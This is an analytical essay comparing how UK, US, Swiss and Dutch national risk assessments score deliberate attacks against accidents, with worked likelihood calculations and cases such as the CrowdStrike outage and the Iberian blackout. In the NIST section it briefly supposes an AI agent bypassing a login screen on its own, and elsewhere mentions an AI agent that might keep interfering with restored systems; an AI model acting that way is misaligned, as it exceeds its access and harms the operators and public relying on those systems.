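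Attacks and accidents were, however, easier to compare in one respect in 2019 than they are now, because officials scored the likelihood of every scenario over the next year, though they considered any risk that could plausibly occur within two. The 2020 public register used the same five probability bands as the present one, so a flood and an attack that each had a 2% chance of happening in a year would both have scored 3. Under the present time windows, the flood would score one point higher than the attack.

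The Academy supported varying the timeline of an assessment according to how quickly the risk changes, which is the government's reason for giving attacks a shorter timeline. But it pointed out that a flood has a different probability over one year than over five. It added that a short timeline may leave no time to build defences, and a long one can make it unclear who is responsible for acting. The government adopted different timelines but has not published a way to convert probabilities between them.

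The Academy made 13 recommendations, none of which was to merge the malicious and non-malicious methods or to change how officials combine intent, capability and vulnerability. It says the government implemented many of the 13 in the 2021/22 assessment. As evidence it cites the government's March 2022 response to *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the report of a House of Lords committee. Later editions show progress on several of the recommendations:

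| What the Academy recommended | What the government has done since |
|---|---|
| Assess chronic risks separately | Removed them from the 2023 register and published a separate analysis in 2025 |
| Review risks when they change, not on a fixed cycle | Moved the classified assessment to rolling updates |
| Reconsider what needs to be secret | Published much more in 2023, but still hides some scores for attacks |
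| Study how risks depend on each other | Encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at each update |
| Use a range of scenarios for each risk | Is reviewing the method, with changes due from 2027 |
| Give likelihood less weight in setting priorities | Checks preparedness in a separate exercise, but keeps likelihood as an axis of the matrix |

Using several scenarios could help with attacks in particular. The Academy warned that a single reasonable worst-case scenario can hide the cumulative risk from many variations with different likelihoods and impacts. If the government prepares for only one variation, an attacker has a reason to choose another. Officials could ask how an attacker would respond to each defence and add that response as a further scenario. This would bring some of Cox's two-level approach into the register without a full game-theory model.

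The Academy's most radical proposal was a matrix that plotted impact against preparedness and left out likelihood. It asked the government to try this on a single risk first. The matrix would make attacks and accidents much easier to compare, because many preparations serve for both. But it would also make an attack that nobody can carry out look as urgent as one that a hostile group is already planning. French and colleagues saw the same weakness in methods that ignore threat. Separate likelihood charts for attacks and accidents would keep the intelligence about threats, and readers would be less likely to compare the two sets of percentages.

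## How do registers treat a failure whose cause is unknown?

When a city loses its water supply, it may take days to find out whether the cause was a fault or an attack. The UK register gives no overall likelihood of the water supply failing, because assessors have to classify a risk as malicious or non-malicious before they estimate its likelihood. For several services, the register has a pair of entries, one for an attack and one for an accident or failure that causes much the same disruption. Readers have to combine the two entries to estimate how likely the disruption is.

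### Paired entries in the 2026 register

Most of the scores below come from the matrix in the UK government's 2026 guide. Those for cyber attacks on data and water infrastructure come from Infosecurity Magazine's report on the new register. The likelihoods cover two years for attacks and five years for all other risks.

| Service | Attack | Accident, failure or natural cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | Cyber attack: 5–25%, impact 3 | Disruption: 5–25%, impact 4 |
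| Water | Cyber attack: 5–25%, impact 3 | Infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water: 5–25%, impact 5 |
| Space services | Deliberate disruption: 5–25%, impact 4 | Accidental disruption: 5–25%, impact 4; severe space weather: 5–25%, impact 4 |
| Electricity | Cyber attacks on infrastructure (group score): 5–25%, impact 3; conventional attacks on infrastructure (group score): 1–5%, impact 4 | National power outage: under 5%, impact 5 |
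| Banking | Cyber attacks on infrastructure (group score): 5–25%, impact 3 | Retail bank failure: 1–5%, impact 3; failure of financial market infrastructure: over 25%, impact 3 |

The guide does not name the two banking failures. In the table, they are assumed to be entries 30a and 30b, in the same order as in earlier registers. The high score for financial market infrastructure fits the 2023 edition, in which the government also rated an accidental failure of that infrastructure as more likely than an attack on it.

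The impact scores are harder to explain than the likelihoods. In 2023 the government described a possible cyber attack that would shut down the whole national electricity transmission system, cutting off everyone without a generator. Households would lose power whether or not an attack caused the failure, but The Record pointed out that the attack was covered by a group score of "moderate", while the failure of the same system had its own entry and was rated "catastrophic".

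Much of this gap comes from grouping scenarios together. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks on infrastructure* (2023) lists nine scenarios under a single number, with targets that include a retail bank, the transport sector and civil nuclear sites. An average over such a varied group is a poor guide to the risk to the electricity grid.

The same thing may have happened to the new entries. The cyber attacks on data, water and police systems all have the same scores as the group. In the water scenario, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, malware leaves a company unable to see or control its own systems, and a large population faces major disruption that could take months to fix. Yet this attack scores only 3 for impact, while water infrastructure failure scores 5. Perhaps the attack would affect far fewer people, but its score could also be an average that hides a worse result for water.

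The space entries are more consistent. The Cabinet Office's 2023 entry for accidents, *Disruption of space-based services*, treats an attack and severe space weather as variations of the same scenario, with similar expected effects on the ground but differences in scale and duration. The register had one major space risk in 2020 and three by 2023, according to CGI's *Threats to UK Space Capabilities*, a study for the UK Space Agency. In the 2026 register, all three are in the same cell of the matrix.

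### Digital resilience failure

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 disrupted airlines, transport networks and public services in many countries. The company's software had no special role in running any of them, but it was installed on their computers. A register with separate entries for banks, hospitals and railways has no obvious place for a fault that affects them all at once.

The "Digital resilience failure" entry fills this gap. Infosecurity Magazine lists its main effects as the loss of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, along with widespread failure of smartphones and other smart devices. The entry scores 4 for both likelihood and impact, with uncertainty ranges of 1% to over 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact.

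The government counts this entry among accidents and systems failures, but an attacker could cause the same outage by the same route. In June 2017 attackers hid the destructive program NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. Like CrowdStrike's customers, the first victims had installed an update from a supplier they trusted. The UK government did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018.

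A planner reading the entry for digital resilience failure should therefore add some chance of a malicious update. The register's cyber attack entries mostly cover particular sectors, so it is not clear where the planner would get an estimate of that chance.

### Combining a pair

Suppose a register gives a water company's supply a 10% chance of failing by accident in the next five years, and a 3% chance of failing through an attack in the next two. Assume that each danger stays constant and that the two are independent. A planner would first convert the attack to five years:

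1 − 0.97^2.5 = 7.3%

The supply avoids disruption only if neither event happens, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.927) = 16.6%

Someone who read only the failure entry would plan for a 10% chance, when the true figure is 16.6%. The difference may decide whether a precaution is worth buying. Suppose an emergency supply costs £14 million and would save £100 million the first time the company needed it. The owner of the failure risk would expect it to save £10 million, and the owner of the attack risk £7.3 million, so neither would buy it. Together they would expect it to save £16.6 million, which is more than it costs.

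Readers can easily consider each register entry in isolation. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for business continuity managers, names water infrastructure failure as one of the two most severe risks facing the UK and lists cyber attacks on water systems separately, among the new risks. BCI reports that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry registers to look for emerging risks, so many may never see either entry.

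Combining entries can also raise the score. The three space entries each score 4 for likelihood. The chance of at least one disruption in five years would be about 21% if all three likelihoods were at the bottom of the 5–25% band, and about 73% if all three were at the top. The combined likelihood would score 5 unless all three were close to the bottom, but the matrix doesn't show a 5 for the loss of satellite services.

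The assumption of independence is doubtful, because old and badly maintained systems are both more likely to fail by accident and easier to attack. Dropping the assumption changes the combined likelihood little. In the water example, the chance of at least one disruption must be between 10% (if attacks occur only in periods when the supply would also fail by accident) and 17.3% (if attacks and accidental failures never occur in the same period).

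A shared weakness affects the chance of suffering both a failure and an attack more than the chance of suffering at least one. Suppose there is an even chance that the company has neglected its systems. If it has, it faces an 18% chance of failure and a 13% chance of attack over five years. If it hasn't, the chances are 2% and 1.7%. The average chance of each is almost the same as before, and the chance of at least one is still about 16%, but the chance of both rises from 0.7% to 1.2%. A company that has just recovered from an accident should therefore treat the accident as a warning about its security too.

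The pair also gives investigators a starting estimate when the supply fails and nobody knows why. At constant rates, the figures in this example imply about 2.1 accidental failures and 1.5 attacks per century, so before anyone has examined the evidence, the chance that a given disruption is an attack is 1.5 ÷ 3.6, or about 42%. Comparing 3% with 10% without adjusting for their different time windows would give only 23%.

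### Four failures, from suspicion to cause

Four recent cases show how long this uncertainty can last:

| Failure | Who led the response | First ruling against an attack | Cause published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024 | CrowdStrike and its customers, with the Cabinet Office coordinating for the UK government | Same day | After 18 days |
| Heathrow substation fire, 20 March 2025 | London Fire Brigade, with National Grid restoring power | About a day | After 104 days |
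| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | Grid operators and the Spanish and Portuguese governments | Next day, provisionally | After 50 days |
| Sweden–Latvia cable damage, 26 January 2025 | Swedish prosecutors and the Swedish Security Service | After 8 days | After 8 days |

CrowdStrike had the easiest diagnosis because it had sent the faulty file itself. The file made the company's security software check a twenty-first value when the program had supplied only twenty. The software read past the end of the list and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and later that morning its chief executive said publicly that this was not a cyber attack. IT staff could then delete the file and restart each machine without searching for an intruder or preserving evidence. The work still took days because many machines needed repair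 by hand. The accident also led to some real attacks by criminals who used the confusion to pose as technical support.

A fire at the North Hyde substation cut power to Heathrow airport, which closed for most of the following day. The Metropolitan Police had no sign of foul play, but their counter-terrorism officers led the initial inquiry, citing the substation's location and the effect on critical infrastructure. By that evening the police were no longer treating the fire as suspicious, and the fire brigade took over the investigation. The national grid operator traced the fire to a transformer component that had failed, most likely because moisture had got in. Engineers had recorded high moisture there in 2018. The possibility of an attack changed who investigated at first, but the airport would have closed whatever the cause.

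The Iberian blackout had the longest period of public doubt about whether it was an attack. Engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning without knowing why it had failed. Spain's grid operator said that day that it had found no sign of a cyber attack on its control systems, but the prime minister would not rule anything out, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. In the government's investigation, one group examined cyber security and another examined how the grid had operated. In June it reported that rising voltage had made power plants disconnect one after another, which raised the voltage further, and that it had found no evidence of a cyber attack. The uncertainty doubled the lines of inquiry but seems to have barely delayed the return of power. The UK government says it has included lessons from this "cascading voltage surge" in its 2026 assessment of a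 national power outage.

After a fibre-optic cable in the Baltic between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland was damaged, Swedish authorities seized a cargo ship, the *Vezhen*, on suspicion of aggravated sabotage. Eight days later, the prosecutor concluded that the ship's anchor had broken the cable because of bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship, and he released the ship. If investigators had assumed an accident from the start, the ship might have left with the evidence.

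Sometimes nobody establishes whether a failure was deliberate. On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* damaged a power cable between Finland and Estonia, and Finnish police boarded it the next day. The cable's operators had it working again by June 2025. That October a Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case because it found that Finland had no jurisdiction, so the ruling did not settle whether the crew had damaged the cable on purpose.

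These cases suggest that responders can usually restore a service before they know the cause. But all four cases in the table turned out to be accidents, so they show the harm of wrongly suspecting an attack but not the harm of missing one. Attacks on the same kinds of infrastructure also happen. NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, cites an attempt in December 2025 to disrupt Poland's energy supply through small, scattered power sources. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes reports of cyber attacks on water systems in at least seven American states in a single month.

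### Where cause-agnostic planning stops working

The case for planning without regard to cause is strongest in the first hours after a failure, when tankers, for example, can deliver water before anyone has found the fault. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the failure of digital systems has immediate and profound effects, whether it comes from an attack or a non-malicious outage.

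Some regulation works the same way. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, the network security rules take an "all-hazards" approach, which requires providers of essential services to manage the risks from hacking, power cuts, equipment failure and human error. Lessons from accidents can also apply to attacks. NPSA, the government's protective security authority, uses a 2021 fire at the French cloud provider OVHCloud as a case study in its guidance on attacks that could put a data centre out of action.

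Shared preparations work less well if someone is trying to defeat them. A storm that cuts the power to a hospital is not especially likely to disable its backup generator, but a saboteur may target the generator first. A planner who counts the generator's full value against both entries in a pair will therefore overestimate the protection it provides against an attack.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. Wiping a computer and reinstalling its software is a quick way to recover from a bad update, but after an intrusion it may erase the record of how the attacker got in. Engineers' need to clear a damaged site also conflicts with detectives' need to preserve it. The UK government's 2026 guide warns that investigations after a terrorist attack can prolong the closure of transport infrastructure such as tunnels. An outage plan that assumes an accident may therefore set an earlier restoration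 time than the police will allow.

This makes it important to agree in advance who is in charge while the cause is unknown. At Heathrow, the police led the inquiry at first and handed it over once the evidence pointed to a fault. Handing an inquiry to the police partway through would be harder, because repair crews might have moved or replaced equipment the police needed to examine before anyone suspected an attack.

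The most urgent limit is the chance of a second strike. A burnt-out pump does not wait for engineers to install a new one before it attacks again, but an intruder who still has access might. Suppose the water company in the earlier example can restart its supply at once or spend a day searching for an intruder, at a cost of £4 million. If there is an intruder and the company restarts at once, there is a 30% chance of a second disruption, costing £50 million. For simplicity, assume the search would always find the intruder and that accidents do not recur. The expected cost of restarting immediately is:

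chance of an attack × 0.3 × £50m

At a 42% chance of attack, this is £6.3 million, so the company should search first. At 23%, the figure we get if we ignore the time windows, it is about £3.5 million, and the company would restart. The decision changes at about 27%. Managers will rarely have such precise numbers, but they do face this choice, and a plan that ignores the cause cannot help them make it. The same calculation applies to anything that might keep interfering after a restart, including an AI agent that investigators have mistaken for a human attacker.

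Blaming and punishing an attacker requires much more certainty than looking for one. A 42% chance is a good reason to spend a day looking for an intruder, but retaliating against another country on that basis would be reckless. The evidence may also stay ambiguous for a long time. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, unstable satellite links make it harder to tell accidental interference from malicious cyber activity. Waiting also weakens deterrence, because an attacker who expects months of doubt has less to fear from being caught. A government may have to apply a different standard of certainty to restoring the service, searching for an intruder and deciding what to say publicly.

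Officials could keep the separate entries and add, for each pair, a linked scenario in which the service has failed and the cause is still unknown, with a combined likelihood over a single period. They could also specify who leads at first, what evidence would move the lead to someone else, and what engineers should check before restarting the service.

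## How do United States assessments classify hazards?

Emergency planners in the United States usually sort risks into three kinds instead of two, because they keep natural disasters separate from accidents. States and cities get this scheme from FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) and Stakeholder Preparedness Review* (2018), the third edition of Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201. FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, distinguishes:

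- natural hazards, which come from acts of nature, such as earthquakes, hurricanes and space weather
- technological hazards, which come from accidents or the failure of systems and structures, such as dam failures, train derailments and releases of hazardous materials
- human-caused incidents, which come from the intentional actions of an adversary, such as armed assaults, chemical attacks and cyber attacks

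The labels "technological" and "human-caused" are misleading, because FEMA uses "human-caused" only for events that an adversary intended. A crash caused by a train driver who misses a red signal therefore counts as technological. In UK terms, natural and technological hazards are non-malicious, and human-caused incidents are malicious.

A community that follows the guide chooses the threats and hazards that concern it most, describes how each might happen locally and what the effects would be, and sets targets for what it should be able to do, such as sheltering a certain number of people for a certain time. This process does not produce a matrix of likelihood and impact. A companion review measures how far the community's present capabilities fall short of the targets. According to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)*,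 the results inform emergency plans, mutual aid agreements, grant spending, training and exercises.

A city might estimate that an earthquake would leave 12,000 people in need of shelter, a dam failure 15,000 and a chemical attack 2,000. If it plans for the worst of these, its target is to shelter 15,000 people. That target doesn't depend on whether the earthquake is likelier than the attack, or on whether the dam fails by accident or sabotage. This approach is close to the Royal Academy of Engineering's idea of plotting impact against preparedness, and it has the same weakness, since a city could spend heavily on a very unlikely scenario.

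The label matters more for capabilities that only an attack requires, such as forensics and attribution, which FEMA includes in its list of core capabilities. A city that lists dam failure only as a technological hazard has little reason to ask whether its repair crews know how to preserve evidence.

### A dam, a chemical release and a cyber incident

FEMA lists dam failure as a technological hazard, although many dams fail in storms. The Edenville Dam in Michigan collapsed in May 2020 after heavy rain, and investigators concluded that loose sand in the embankment had suddenly lost its strength. FEMA classifies a dam failure by the structure that failed rather than the natural event that triggered it, which is reasonable in this case because a sounder dam would have survived the same rain.

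A dam failure caused by sabotage would count as human-caused, but from downstream it could look identical to an accidental one. US prosecutors say that in 2013 an Iranian hacker got into the control system of the small Bowman Dam in New York State. He could not have opened the dam's gate, because workers had disconnected it for maintenance. If the gate had opened, the operators might well have looked for a fault first.

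Under FEMA's definition, an accidental chemical release is technological and a chemical attack is human-caused. A deliberate release counts as human-caused only if its purpose is hostile. In February 2023, a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Three days later, officials had crews release and burn the vinyl chloride in five tank cars because they feared an explosion. The event remains technological because they were trying to prevent harm.

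Cyber incidents fit the scheme worst. FEMA's examples of human-caused hazards include cyber attacks on data and on infrastructure, but its technological examples include no software failures. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's would have to go under a broader category, such as utility disruption. FEMA has also classified cyber incidents inconsistently. In a toolkit for the guide's first edition, FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Guide* (2012), both references for technological incidents are about cyber security, while all the references for human-caused incidents are about terrorism or violent extremism. FEMA's later *Planning Considerations Cyber Incidents* (2023) starts from the interruption, whether it comes from a natural hazard, human error, equipment failure or a malicious attack.

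Other official lists use the same words with different meanings. Georgia's emergency management agency (GEMA) classifies spills and leaks of hazardous material as human-caused hazards, along with radiological releases, whether "technical" or "hostile". A FEMA course glossary combines technological hazards and intentional acts into a single category, "adversarial/human-caused hazards".

| Event | FEMA's 2018 guide | Georgia | FEMA's course glossary |
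|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | technological | technological | adversarial/human-caused |
| Accidental chemical release | technological | human-caused | adversarial/human-caused |
| Cyber attack | human-caused | human-caused | adversarial/human-caused |

Anyone who added up "human-caused" hazards from lists like these would be counting leaking tanks together with terrorist attacks.

### The Strategic National Risk Assessment

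In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) led the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which compared risks to the whole country. It covered 23 "national-level events": nine natural, four accidental and ten adversarial. The natural events included pandemics, floods and hurricanes. The accidental ones were food contamination, chemical spills, radiological releases and dam failure. The adversarial ones ranged from armed assault to nuclear terrorism and included two entries for cyber attacks.

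For natural hazards, analysts could count past events damaging enough to qualify, such as hurricanes that cost more than $100 million. For attacks, they relied much more on experts' judgement. In July and August 2011, for example, the project team asked experts from several intelligence agencies how many cyber attacks per year to expect. The answers were the group's opinion, and none of the agencies formally vetted them. *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft of the assessment's revision, describes this process and carries over the 2011 cyber entries.

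The frequencies are classified, so the unclassified summaries only refer to the table that contains them. The team also found no defensible estimates of deaths, injuries or economic losses. This leaves two findings for the entry on attacks against data, that nobody would have to leave home and that the environment would not be harmed. The first finding follows from the entry's definition, which excludes attacks that directly affect the physical world.

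The two cyber entries also have different thresholds. An attack on data counts only if it causes at least $1 billion in losses, while an attack with physical effects counts if it kills one person or costs $100 million. Anyone with access to the classified table would have to allow for this difference when comparing the two frequencies.

In 2013 officials renamed "cyber attack against data" to "cyber event affecting data" in response to stakeholders' concerns. The frequencies still cover only intentional attacks, although the new name seems to include accidents. They exclude accidental breaches, natural disasters and equipment malfunctions.

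The assessment had no category for accidents in which an automated system does as much harm as an attack. The team gave its experts one such example, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. The draft describes the volatility as unintentional and uses it to illustrate how much damage a sophisticated attack could do. But an identical crash would not have counted towards the entry's frequency, and none of the four accidental events covered it.

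In April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to it. He pleaded guilty the following year. An event can have both an accidental mechanism and a malicious contributor, and investigators may take years to find the malicious contributor.

The American method does avoid a problem in the UK register, because it measures the likelihood of both attacks and hazards in events per year. If analysts expect an attack and a flood each to occur about once every twelve years, both have a frequency of about 0.08 per year, whereas the UK's two time windows would give the flood a higher score. Using an annual frequency does not improve the guess about the attacker, but it puts that guess in the same units as the estimate for the flood.

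The assessment also includes a formula for psychological distress, in which intent has no separate role:

people significantly distressed = *f* × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × people displaced)

Experts chose the factor *f*, which runs from 1.0 for familiar events to 1.3 for unfamiliar ones that people dread or that pose a continuing threat. An event that killed 10 people, injured 200 and displaced 1,000 would count as distressing 750 people at a factor of 1.0 and 975 at 1.3. Experts gave the cyber attack on data a factor of 1.0, so an attack did not automatically count as more distressing than an accident.

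### RAND's method for the Department of Homeland Security

DHS also has to review its strategy every four years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, criticised how DHS used risk assessments in the first two reviews. DHS did not use risk information to carry out the 2010 review, and it did not document its methods for the 2014 review well enough for anyone to reproduce the results or test the assumptions. GAO also wanted DHS to consult its own agencies earlier and more consistently.

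DHS asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, for a method that would meet these criticisms. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) describes the result. The researchers drew on earlier government assessments and adapted an existing method for ranking risks, but they could not recreate all of the previous analysis because nobody had published its method.

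United States assessments define a threat as an event caused by an individual or group with both the intent and the capability to do harm, and a hazard as a naturally occurring event that leads to harm. Neither definition covers accidents, but the final list of 28 threats and hazards includes the failure of critical infrastructure through human error or age, under the heading "infrastructure hazards".

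That single entry covers fifteen kinds of failure, including airline crashes, internet outages, bridge collapses, oil spills and nuclear plant failures. An earlier draft had six infrastructure entries, which the team merged on the recommendation of a DHS directorate. Attacks have ten entries, seven for terrorism and three for cyber. RAND's list makes accidents hard to tell apart, whereas the averaging of scores in the UK register mostly hides differences between attacks.

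Two other entries fit the definitions badly. "Mass migration" is among the illegal activities, which RAND counts as threats, although its own description says the migrants are generally fleeing persecution or physical harm. They do not intend to hurt the United States. Electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics, is under "other", although a terrorist's nuclear device might produce one. The headings seem to reflect how DHS organises its work more than any consistent test of intent.

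To make the list, a risk also had to be one that DHS was charged with reducing, in a leading or major supporting role. Drought and wildfire were included after FEMA argued that DHS had a significant part in dealing with them. Cyber theft of private companies' data was left out, partly because DHS's role was unclear. A risk outside the department's responsibilities would have failed this test, however serious or likely it was. AI is not on the list, and the US government assessed catastrophic risk from AI later, in a separate exercise.

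Willis and colleagues used the same measures for every entry. Their frequency scale runs from daily to once in a thousand years, with no separate time window for attacks. For deaths, injuries and economic damage, they give both an annual average and the greatest impact of a single episode, each with low, best and high estimates. The annual average helps with risks such as human trafficking, which harms a few people at a time but many over a year. The UK's reasonable worst-case scenario would capture only the single episode.

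They also rate the precision of each assessment. They count the powers of ten between the low and high estimates for deaths, injuries and economic damage, then add the three counts. For example, if the estimates of annual deaths run from tens to thousands, the count for deaths is two. If the estimates for injuries and damage each span one power of ten, the total is four, which is "medium" precision. A total of up to two is "high", and a total of five or six, or an unknown range, is "low".

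Data on many of the cyber threats were so limited that Willis and colleagues recorded the impacts as unknown. They asked only DHS for data, and did not approach the Federal Bureau of Investigation about terrorism. They also acknowledge that a different group of officials following the same steps might choose different risks.

Publishing the method addresses much of GAO's complaint about documentation, but the summary sheets for the 28 risks are in a separate volume that is not public. Outsiders can therefore check how RAND meant to compare an attack with an accident, but not the results.

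### NIST's four threat sources

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for federal agencies, uses a finer division for risks to computer systems. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, known as SP 800-30 and last revised in 2012, has four kinds of threat source:

| Threat source | Examples | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | a hacker, a malicious employee, a competitor, a foreign state | capability, intent and targeting |
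| Accidental | a user or administrator who makes a mistake | range of effects |
| Structural | failure of equipment, cooling or software | range of effects |
| Environmental | fire, flood, loss of an outside power supply | range of effects |

NIST uses "threat" for all four categories, whereas the UK government and RAND reserve the word for deliberate harm. NIST also splits FEMA's technological category into mistakes and breakdowns. This is useful because training may prevent mistakes, such as an administrator deleting the wrong file, but will not prevent breakdowns, such as a disk wearing out.

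Assessors rate capability, intent and targeting only for adversaries, because other sources of risk, such as floods, do not seek out weak points. British officials assess attacks separately for much the same reason. Likelihood also has a different meaning for each group. For an adversary, the assessor judges how likely it is to start an attack, on a verbal scale from highly unlikely to almost certain. For the other sources, the assessor judges how often the event happens, and "moderate" means between one and ten times a year. Both scales use the same five labels, from very low to very high, so a moderate chance of an attack and a moderate chance of a disk failure look comparable, even though only the disk failure has a stated frequency.

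Under this scheme, an AI agent that bypassed a login screen on its own would probably count as software, which is a structural source. The assessor would then rate the range of effects, as for a crashed program, and would not be prompted to ask about the agent's capabilities or targets. Those questions would be useful even if nobody had intended the intrusion. NIST asks them only about adversaries because, when it wrote the guide, only people and organisations were likely to choose targets.

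### A register of "natural and malign risks"

President Trump's March 2025 order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, gave the national security adviser 240 days to coordinate a single National Risk Register that quantifies "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and their users. The register's scope is narrower than that of the UK register, which also covers emergencies that leave infrastructure intact. According to the law firm Wiley's article *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*, the register is meant to guide the intelligence agencies, investment by companies and states, and federal budget priorities.

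Using one set of numbers to divide a budget between natural disasters and deliberate attacks would be difficult. The National Research Council advised DHS in 2010 against combining terrorism and natural disasters in one indicator, and neither RAND nor the Strategic National Risk Assessment managed to quantify the impact of most cyber attacks.

The same order starts a review of national preparedness policy. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee quotes one of its aims, to "move away from an all-hazards approach". That could weaken the logic of FEMA's capability targets, in which one shelter or generator counts toward preparedness for many hazards, but it may not if officials only mean to set clearer priorities among hazards.

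The register was due in mid-November 2025. It is unclear whether officials have finished it or whether FEMA has changed its guidance because of the order.

Taken literally, "natural and malign" leaves out accidents. A dam failure caused by the owner's neglect is neither a natural disaster nor the work of an enemy, and neither is a faulty software update. The drafters may have used "natural" loosely, as RAND did when it defined hazards as naturally occurring and then listed industrial accidents among them. But if officials followed the wording, the register would omit the cause of all four failures in the previous section's table, including the CrowdStrike outage and the broken Baltic cable.

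## How do other countries separate deliberate acts from accidents?

The American Strategic National Risk Assessment measured attacks and hazards in the same unit, events per year, although experts had to guess the figures for attacks. Swiss officials assess attacks alongside accidents but chose not to guess a frequency for attacks. Dutch analysts use the same likelihood classes for both, with different rules for choosing the class. Some other governments leave attacks out of their published assessments.

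### Switzerland: plausibility instead of frequency

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) reviews the national risk analysis every five years. The 2025 edition has 44 hazard files, according to FOCP's *Risk matrix and hazard files*. Under FOCP's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), experts outline three scenarios for each hazard (significant, major and extreme) and assess the major one. They estimate its damage on twelve indicators and convert the result into Swiss francs, counting each death as CHF 7.4 million. Attacks and accidents go through the same steps, so their totals are comparable.

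For accidents and natural hazards, the experts estimate how often the scenario would occur, from at least once in 30 years to less than once in 30,000 years. For malicious events they rate plausibility instead, because FOCP argues that nobody can reliably state the frequency of an attack. FOCP cites Brown and Cox's 2011 paper, so one side of the American argument has influenced a national method.

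The plausibility rating has four ingredients:

- intelligence about whether anyone intends to carry out this attack or a similar one
- past attacks of the same kind anywhere in the world, including foiled ones
- technical feasibility, such as the equipment and knowledge needed
- operational feasibility, such as the people, money and preparation time needed

The first two produce an index of intent and ability, and the last two produce an index of feasibility. Both indices run from 1 to 5. Their average, in steps of half a point, is the plausibility rating, which runs from "hardly plausible" to "highly plausible". The rating describes how conceivable the event is as of 2025 and has no time window.

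The Federal Intelligence Service alone rates the intelligence for most attacks. The national cyber security centre does this for the cyber attack scenario, and the federal police for civil unrest. This allows secret evidence to enter the assessment as a single rating, but outside experts can hardly challenge that rating because they cannot see its basis. The unrest scenario also does not fit the usual idea of malice well. A riot may have no single perpetrator, so the police look for "collective intentionality" in the population.

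Averaging intent and feasibility can produce a middling rating even when one of them is very low. If a group is determined to carry out an almost impossible attack, intent scores 5 and feasibility 1, so the average is 3, or "quite plausible". An easy attack that nobody seems to want also gets a 3. If assessors multiplied probabilities instead, a value near zero for either factor would bring the result close to zero. FOCP's description of "quite plausible" ranges from easy to complex attacks and from clear signs of intent to none. Experts review the calculated rating and can correct it, which may catch the worst cases.

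FOCP plots the results on two diagrams. Both show damage in francs on the horizontal axis, but the vertical axis shows frequency on one and plausibility on the other. FOCP states that readers can compare damage across the diagrams but not vertical positions. FOCP's public brochure, *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*, prints the diagrams on separate pages, which makes the vertical positions harder to compare.

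The experts do compare the two kinds of risk. After the individual assessments, they hold workshops to check each scenario's position against the others, both malicious and non-malicious, and may move a rating by at most one unit. One workshop covers attacks together with accidental nuclear, biological and chemical events. This is sensible because the same people often understand both chemical attacks and chemical leaks.

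The Swiss have refined this approach over more than a decade. FOCP's *Risikobericht 2012*, published under the office's German abbreviation, BABS, already used plausibility for deliberate events. For the 2020 edition, FOCP reassessed all the deliberate events with a new method, which added the indicators to the earlier survey of expert opinion. The 2025 edition dropped attacks on hazardous goods carried by rail, because security measures had made them implausible. It also dropped data centre outages, which FOCP considered less critical than five years earlier. Shortly afterwards, the UK added two entries for data infrastructure.

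The main drawback of the Swiss method is that its plausibility scores only rank events. A score of 4 means an event is more plausible than one scored 2, but does not mean it is twice as likely. Officials therefore cannot multiply the score by the damage to get an expected loss, or combine it with the frequency of an accident to work out how often a service will fail.

### The Netherlands: one set of classes, two sets of rules

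The Dutch assessment comes from the Analysts Network National Security (ANV), which includes research institutes and both of the country's intelligence services. ANV (2019) said that in the previous edition it assessed malicious and non-malicious threats "in the same manner" so that readers could compare them. In the guidelines for the latest edition, ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the method is only partly the same for the two kinds of threat.

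Both kinds of scenario receive a likelihood class from A (very unlikely) to E (very likely), and for both the period is five years. This avoids the UK's problem with two time windows. But analysts choose the class by different tests:

| Class | Hazard or accident: chance in five years | Deliberate act: starting class |
|---|---|---|
| A | under 0.05% | no concrete indications, and not conceivable |
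| B | 0.05–0.5% | no concrete indications, but somewhat conceivable |
| C | 0.5–5% | no concrete indications, but conceivable |
| D | 5–50% | very conceivable, with some indications that it will happen |
| E | 50–100% | concrete indications that someone could carry it out |

For a deliberate act, the analysts then adjust the class for the target's vulnerability. They raise it by one if the target has little or no resistance to the attack, and lower it by one if the target has strong resistance. The guidelines give examples of highly vulnerable targets, such as a building with several entrances and no burglar protection, or a computer system without good backups or an emergency plan.

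The deliberate classes have no percentages, but a reader who sees an attack and a flood both in class D will probably assume that the attack has a 5–50% chance of happening, a figure no analyst has given. This reading also makes the adjustment for vulnerability large. Each class covers chances ten times as high as the class below, so moving up two classes, from a strong target to a weak one, multiplies the apparent likelihood by a hundred.

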